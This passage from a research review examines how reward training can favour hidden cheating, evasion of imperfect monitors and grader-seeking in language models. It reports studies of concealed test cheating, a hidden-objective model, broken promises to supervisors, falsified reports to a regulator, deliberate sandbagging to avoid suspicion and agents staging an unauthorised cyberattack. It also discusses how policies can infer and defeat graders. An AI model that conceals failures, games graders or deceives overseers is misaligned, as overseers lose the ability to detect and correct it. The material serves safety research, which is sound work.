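Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and that c and k are both 0.05. Without a penalty, open cheating earns 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.90, so the agent cheats openly. With the penalty, open cheating earns 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.70. The agent still cheats on every such task, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 90% to 20%, and a developer could mistake the drop for a large improvement.

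A heavier penalty can work in principle. If the monitor also flags honest attempts with probability f, and every flagged attempt pays a fine φ on top of any lost reward, honesty becomes the better choice when

φ(d_K − f) > 1 − d_K − c − k.

With a false alarm rate of 2%, the fine in this example has to exceed 3.9 times the reward. In an example from the preprint, it has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. If the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, as when the two look identical, no fine is large enough. The alternative is to arrange the task so that cheating earns nothing even when undetected. Concealed cheating then has only drawbacks, so the agent has no reason to conceal anything.

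In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) applies a similar analysis to agents that receive a reward for completing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase the average reward, training can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what its developers want. Baum argues that training can also favour *motivated reasoning*, in which an agent reasons towards a convenient conclusion, even if the reasoning itself is never scored. The justifications that Williams and colleagues found in their models' reasoning fit this description.

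In an analysis published in December, Baum tries to explain the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seemed to violate safety instructions that the agents understood. Baum argues that separate alignment training may not prevent this, because an agent that can tell this training from its work on tasks can learn to follow the rules only during the training. Further training on tasks may also make the agent better at evading its monitor. Improving the monitor helps, but Baum expects the agent to adapt again.

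A reward model that gives low scores to the failures it recognises is an imperfect monitor in this sense. Training the drawer-opening robots against such a reward model made the failures it missed more common. The robots had nothing to conceal and no way to conceal it, so training can select for undetected failures even when the agent isn't trying to hide them.

Both analyses show which behaviour a reward favours, but training does not always find that behaviour. A policy that almost never conceals its cheating has few chances to learn that concealment increases its reward, and a KL penalty further discourages rare behaviour. In experiments that added a deception detector to the reward, models sometimes became honest and sometimes hid their deception. Stronger KL regularisation favoured honesty.

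### A model built to exploit reward-model errors

A policy that had learned what its evaluator rewards could also exploit errors it had never encountered in training. Researchers at Anthropic built such a model for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on documents describing 52 supposed errors of the reward models used in RLHF, then trained it to exploit most of them and conceal this.

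The model also exploited the remaining errors, which it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. Direct selection can't explain this, so the model must have used what it had learned about reward models, whether or not it said so when it answered.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, while the fourth, which did not have the model's weights or training data, failed. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released an open replication built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model so that other researchers can test their auditing methods. Because the developers deliberately gave the model its objective, the experiment shows only that such an objective can exist and survive questioning, not whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

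### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a model from an ordinary training run. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, which can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They distinguish this from having learned behaviour that scores well, which requires no concept of reward.

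Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

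grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader against the users. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation.

A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why one set of documents would not be enough. A model that read only that graders like comprehensions might write more of them simply because the documents mentioned them, or because it inferred that users like them too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since models often suspect they are being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, identified one such prompt as a test and submitted code in the style the users preferred.

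The main results come from checkpoints of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during reinforcement learning. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties, such as users and leadership, against each other. Training therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

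The same method worked on honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
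|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any of the documents. Its honesty in the other condition depended on its belief that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who saw only that condition would have misjudged the model. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

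To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. The mean grader gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. They also trained three versions, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each sided with the party it had learned to please.

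This is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on its beliefs about a grader, since those beliefs were what differed between the two copies. Reinforcement learning is also part of the explanation. It evidently favoured responsiveness to graders, perhaps because working out what a grader will reward is useful in many different tasks.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is acting to satisfy a grader. The two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring it out, but acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose striking transcripts to publish, so these examples show what the reasoning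 looks like but not how common it is.

They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is deliberate one-sided imitation, since the model knowingly made a dishonest result look like an honest one.

Knowledge of this kind makes obfuscation easier, because a policy that can identify its bad outputs can disguise them with a smaller KL shift. For example, a model that can detect when it has broken a promise or copied an answer can disguise just those outputs. It may also exploit a weakness that earlier checkpoints never found, and measurements of the signal lost so far would then underestimate how much it could remove.

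However, Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether any grader's scores had become less informative. Their documents also described automated graders like those developers use for tasks with checkable answers, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. The results therefore show a disposition that could lead to obfuscation in RLHF, but they do not show that it has done so.

The disposition may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, on a different model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. But it means reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not always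 produce reward-seeking that this method can detect.

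## Whether hiding, varying or retraining the reward model restores the signal

A policy that can work out what its grader rewards can disguise its failures with a smaller shift, so an obvious defence is to stop it from finding out. Fathi proposes two ways for an observer to escape the limit when the actor has enough obfuscation capacity to erase the evidence. The observer can keep its choice of measure secret or rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

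### Choosing the measure after the evidence is fixed

In the first, an auditor picks a measure at random and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the choice without revealing it. The auditor reveals the choice only after the actor has produced its evidence. An actor with limited computing power can't work out the choice from the string, so it has to guard against every measure the auditor might have picked.

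Suppose ten independent cues each separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones as well as hedging does, at 0.223 nats. An actor who knows that the auditor will check hedging can defeat the check with a budget of 0.223 nats per pile, but one who doesn't know which cue the auditor will check has to equalise all ten, which takes 2.23 nats. If the second actor spreads 0.223 nats evenly over the ten cues, each keeps about 0.10 nats, or 44% of its signal, and the auditor can still reach the right answer with enough summaries.

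An auditor who checked all ten cues every time would be just as hard to defeat as one who secretly chose which cues to check. Secrecy therefore saves the auditor work but adds no evidence. If skipping an installation and hiding a failed one leave the same log, no test of the log can distinguish them, even if the test is chosen in secret.

Fathi's second route applies to institutions that accept evidence only in a few fixed forms, such as templates. Working out which combination of forms cancels the signal may then be computationally hard. A language model writes free text, so it has far more room to adjust. Hardness results also usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, whereas an actor gains a lot from an approximate solution. In the Gaussian example, a tenth of the budget needed for complete confusion already removed about half the signal.

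### What each reward gives away

A sealed measure works because the actor gets no feedback until its evidence is final, whereas in RLHF every response gets a score. A few scores can be enough to identify a simple secret. Suppose the developer secretly rewards one of 1,024 possible cues, each of which appears at random in half of all responses. Ten well-chosen responses identify the rewarded cue, and twenty random ones almost certainly do. Agnihotri and Kapoor's short maths run scored 25,600 responses. A real reward model depends on many cues at once, but the policy only needs to find changes that raise the score, not reconstruct the model.

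Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, showed that a language model can identify an exploit from rewards and describe it in writing. They used GEPA, a method that improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. One model attempts a batch of tasks. A second reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions, and GEPA keeps the versions that score better. They built three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by following the hint.

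When the rewritten instructions made the first model exploit a flaw often, the instructions usually described the exploit in plain words. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning and needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts to converge. Most of the GEPA runs explicitly asked the second model to look for exploits, and the researchers had chosen exploits simple enough to need no reasoning. The experiments therefore show only that scores can reveal a flaw quickly.

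Developers can use the leak themselves by running such an optimiser first and reading what it finds. Deleting the offending instructions lowered the flawed reward, reduced the exploit and raised the true reward. The method detects a weakness and removes one policy's use of it, but doesn't fix the reward function.

Switching at random between several reward models during training doesn't hide them from the policy. Over many updates, this pushes the policy in the same direction as training on their average score would, so the policy learns whatever raises that average.

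### Measures kept out of training

A measure that never supplies a reward gives the policy much less to learn from. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived how much such a measure changes when a policy trains to the optimum on a different score. If r is the training score and m the held-out measure, the change in the average of m is

covariance of m with exp(r/β) / (average of exp(r/β)),

computed over the reference policy's responses. Suppose the held-out measure overrates answers with many citations. If the training score is independent of the number of citations, the covariance with that error is zero, and training doesn't inflate the measure. If both favour citations, training on one also exploits the other.

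Two reward models trained in similar ways are likely to overlap like this. Bai and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to drive RLHF and the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that even this gap may understate the problem, because both reward models were pretrained on the same data. In their experiments, they judged policies with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and with a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. They found more over-optimisation when they used the language model.

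Choosing between policies by a held-out measure also leaks information about the measure, though slowly. Picking one of 16 checkpoints reveals at most four bits, and a hundred choices between two versions reveal at most a hundred. Suppose the 16 checkpoints are equally good, but their held-out scores vary normally with a standard deviation of σ because some suit the measure's quirks. The winner's score is then 1.77σ too high on average, the same gain as in best-of-16 sampling. Testing on more prompts reduces random error, but not the effect of a quirk that applies to every prompt. Developers who reuse a held-out measure for years are in effect training on it through their choices of policy.

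### Ensembles and the errors their members share

The average of several reward models can be a better target than any one of them. If the models make different errors, a response that one overrates will probably not be overrated by the others.

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also tested two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score from any member, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement. The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it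 also required a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But two from different pretraining runs picked a different best response from the same 16 more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more.

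The ensembles improved results, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries that a single model chose by best-of-n beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons on average. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs.

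Policies trained against reward model ensembles still found five exploits that every member rewarded. The assistant policy wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Disagreement between members didn't reveal these exploits, because the members all made the same mistake far from their training data.

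Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved in general that as more reward models drawn from the same process are averaged, the policy trained on the average approaches the policy that training on the process's mean score would produce. The error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of models. If the mean score is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the trained policy closer to the biased policy.

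For example, suppose a single reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time, scores among the good responses and among the bad ones vary only because of the model's errors, and all members of an ensemble share half of the error variance. Averaging five members cuts the error variance to 60% of its original value, which raises the Chernoff information from 0.41 to 0.68 nats and the accuracy to 95%. With infinitely many members, the accuracy reaches only 96.5%. An ensemble can therefore add signal to the score, but these figures are for the reference policy's responses, and training then favours responses that exploit the shared errors. Plain averaging does not change the policy's KL budget, while the cautious rules discourage the policy from moving to responses on which members disagree.

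### Compressing the response before scoring it

InfoRM, the method of Miao and colleagues, tries to remove misleading cues from a single reward model. The model first compresses each response into an internal code with some random noise, then computes the score from the code alone. Training maximises

information about people's choices − b × other information about the text,

where b sets how strongly to compress. A cue that doesn't help to predict the choices should be dropped from the code, so the policy gains nothing by adding it.

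InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on new comparisons from the datasets used in training, but more accurate on other benchmarks. On RewardBench, for instance, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama 2 and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5. This is some evidence that the method improves the signal on unfamiliar responses, the kind a policy comes to produce during training.

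Miao and colleagues combine the compressed code with a penalty on the policy. For each response, they measure how far its code lies from the codes of the starting policy's responses, scaled by how much those codes normally vary in each direction. They then reduce the score in proportion to this distance. Unlike the KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the code stays in the usual region. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers from each Llama 3 policy; the remaining comparisons were ties.

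| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts, wins and losses | Harmlessness prompts, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 40.5% and 20.1% | 69.2% and 6.5% |
| InfoRM against an averaged ensemble | 37.3% and 21.3% | 52.7% and 11.7% |
| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 63.1% and 12.1% | 25.1% and 27.3% |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against the same | 71.2% and 6.9% | 42.1% and 18.8% |

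On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM alone did no better than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, and its win rate still declined late in training. Adding the distance penalty largely prevented this decline, so compression was not enough without a limit on how far the policy could move.

The method doesn't fully address obfuscation, because compression removes only cues that don't predict people's choices. In the summary example, hedging does predict them before training, so the code would keep it, and the policy could then erase its meaning by removing hedges from unfaithful summaries. The distance penalty might not stop this, since an unfaithful summary that imitates ordinary faithful ones moves towards the usual region. The outlier count described earlier could miss these summaries for the same reason, and it only detects a problem. Miao and colleagues had no gold reward to check against.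 They used GPT-4 to judge the quality of the answers and to identify exploits from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition.

### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

R2M, from Huang and colleagues, gives the reward model evidence that isn't in the text. It records the policy's hidden states while the policy writes a response. A small added component extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's representation of the response, giving the extracted information more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M retrains this component and the final scoring layer. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the method adds little computation.

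Retraining uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one scored lowest as rejected. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores, to counter the near-identical scores that appeared late in training.

A reward model that learns from its own rankings could entrench its mistakes, and one control suggests that this happened. When the researchers retrained only the scoring layer on these rankings, without hidden states, the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. With hidden states, it rose to 81.6%. On a chat benchmark that corrects for length, a Llama 3 policy's win rate rose from 28.4% to 31.0% with the scoring layer alone and to 34.5% with the full method. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the hidden states evidently carried useful information.

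The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. This suggests R2M adds signal, at least for responses like those in the test set. Widening the gaps between scores adds no signal because it doesn't change the ranking. R2M doesn't shrink the policy's budget, and policies trained with it moved further from their reference in KL than those trained without it.

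Huang and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the policy's own later outputs, where a loss of signal would appear. Using hidden states as evidence is also risky, because the policy produces those too. Once they affect the reward, training can favour internal states that score well, just as it favours wording that scores well. Reading hidden states without feeding the result back into training would avoid that pressure.

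### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

Retraining the reward model on human comparisons of the policy's latest responses directly addresses the mismatch between old comparisons and new outputs.

How much retraining can recover depends on which cues remain in the text. In the earlier example, where unfaithful summaries hedge less often than faithful ones, fresh labels would teach the reward model to reverse its rule, raising its accuracy on mixed pairs from 42.5% to 57.5%. If both kinds hedge equally often, relabelling cannot make hedging informative again. But a labeller who checks the summaries against the post might notice the invented names in unfaithful ones, and the reward model could then learn that cue instead. If the labeller sees only a log in which the failure is hidden, the new labels will contain the same mistake as the old ones.

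*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabelling by a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Restarting also stops KL from accumulating across rounds, so this version limits the policy's budget as well as raising the signal.

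A gold model gives consistent labels without human effort, so the test is favourable to relabelling. In practice, each round needs thousands of new judgements, and the policy starts adapting to the new reward model as soon as training resumes.

### When the policy supplies the comparisons

Another weakness of relabelling is that people can only compare responses the policy wrote. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies cases where a policy's better answers also contain an unwanted bias. A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to value the bias along with the quality.

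They built such a policy by training Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer equally often when a prompt contained "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the policy's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair for training a reward model.

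In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while only the rejected one did in 0.12%. The judge did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the two had similar content. Twenty people who repeated the task on 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The resulting reward model still learned to favor the keyword, scoring the version that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of pairs with similar content.

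Training then raised the share of answers that mentioned the keyword, AI, from 19.4% to 100% with both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% with best-of-16. The KL penalty in the PPO runs was far too weak to prevent this. Moving from 19.4% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.64 nats, which at the β of 0.001 used in those runs lowers the reward by less than 0.002 points, while the reward model scored the keyword version 0.61 points higher on average.

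Best-of-n also amplified nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Nike, and a tendency towards self-preservation. Even without the trigger phrase, best-of-16 raised the share of biased answers from 45.4% to 97.2% in a policy that linked the keyword to quality on all prompts. A slight difference in quality was enough to raise the share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share didn't rise when biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

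This is not obfuscation in the strict sense, because the answers improved as the bias grew and the score still favoured the better ones. The comparisons did not give the reward model a way to distinguish the bias from quality.

Replacing the reward model prevents only one of the two ways the bias can spread. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar. Best-of-n still amplified the keyword because the better answers contained it. A reward model trained on the tampered comparisons also passed some of the bias to policies in which the keyword was not linked to better answers. With PPO, the keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in a Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in a Llama model. In a further test, the bias became stronger under best-of-n once a biased answer was preferred to an unbiased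 one in 5% of the comparisons.

Relabelling eventually reduced the bias. In each round, the researchers ranked new answers from the best policy so far, added the comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted from the initial policy. The keyword spread as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. This reduction is not reassuring, because by then nearly all the added answers mentioned AI, so most new pairs gave no information about the keyword's effect and diluted the earlier pairs. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

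Reward models designed to resist exploitation showed the same trade-off. With PPO and an earlier version of InfoRM, at most 59% of answers contained the keyword, but the trained policy beat the initial one only 64% of the time. With RRM, which adds artificial comparisons to teach the reward model which features are irrelevant, the keyword's share reached 67% and the win rate was 70%. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword spread to every answer.

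Hahm and colleagues also propose detecting tampering by sampling 512 answers to a prompt and checking whether the hidden states form two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering policy and two for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts, so the method can help find a trigger. But it was poor at detecting triggered prompts, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a false positive rate of 56%.

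Breaking the link between bias and answer quality prevented the bias from being amplified, which suggests that developers could give labellers pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected bias. This requires a developer to suspect the bias first, and it corrects only the reward model, so the policy's better answers may still carry the bias. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the link into their policy and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. They cite Fulay and colleagues, who had found that reward models trained only to prefer true statements could still show a political bias.
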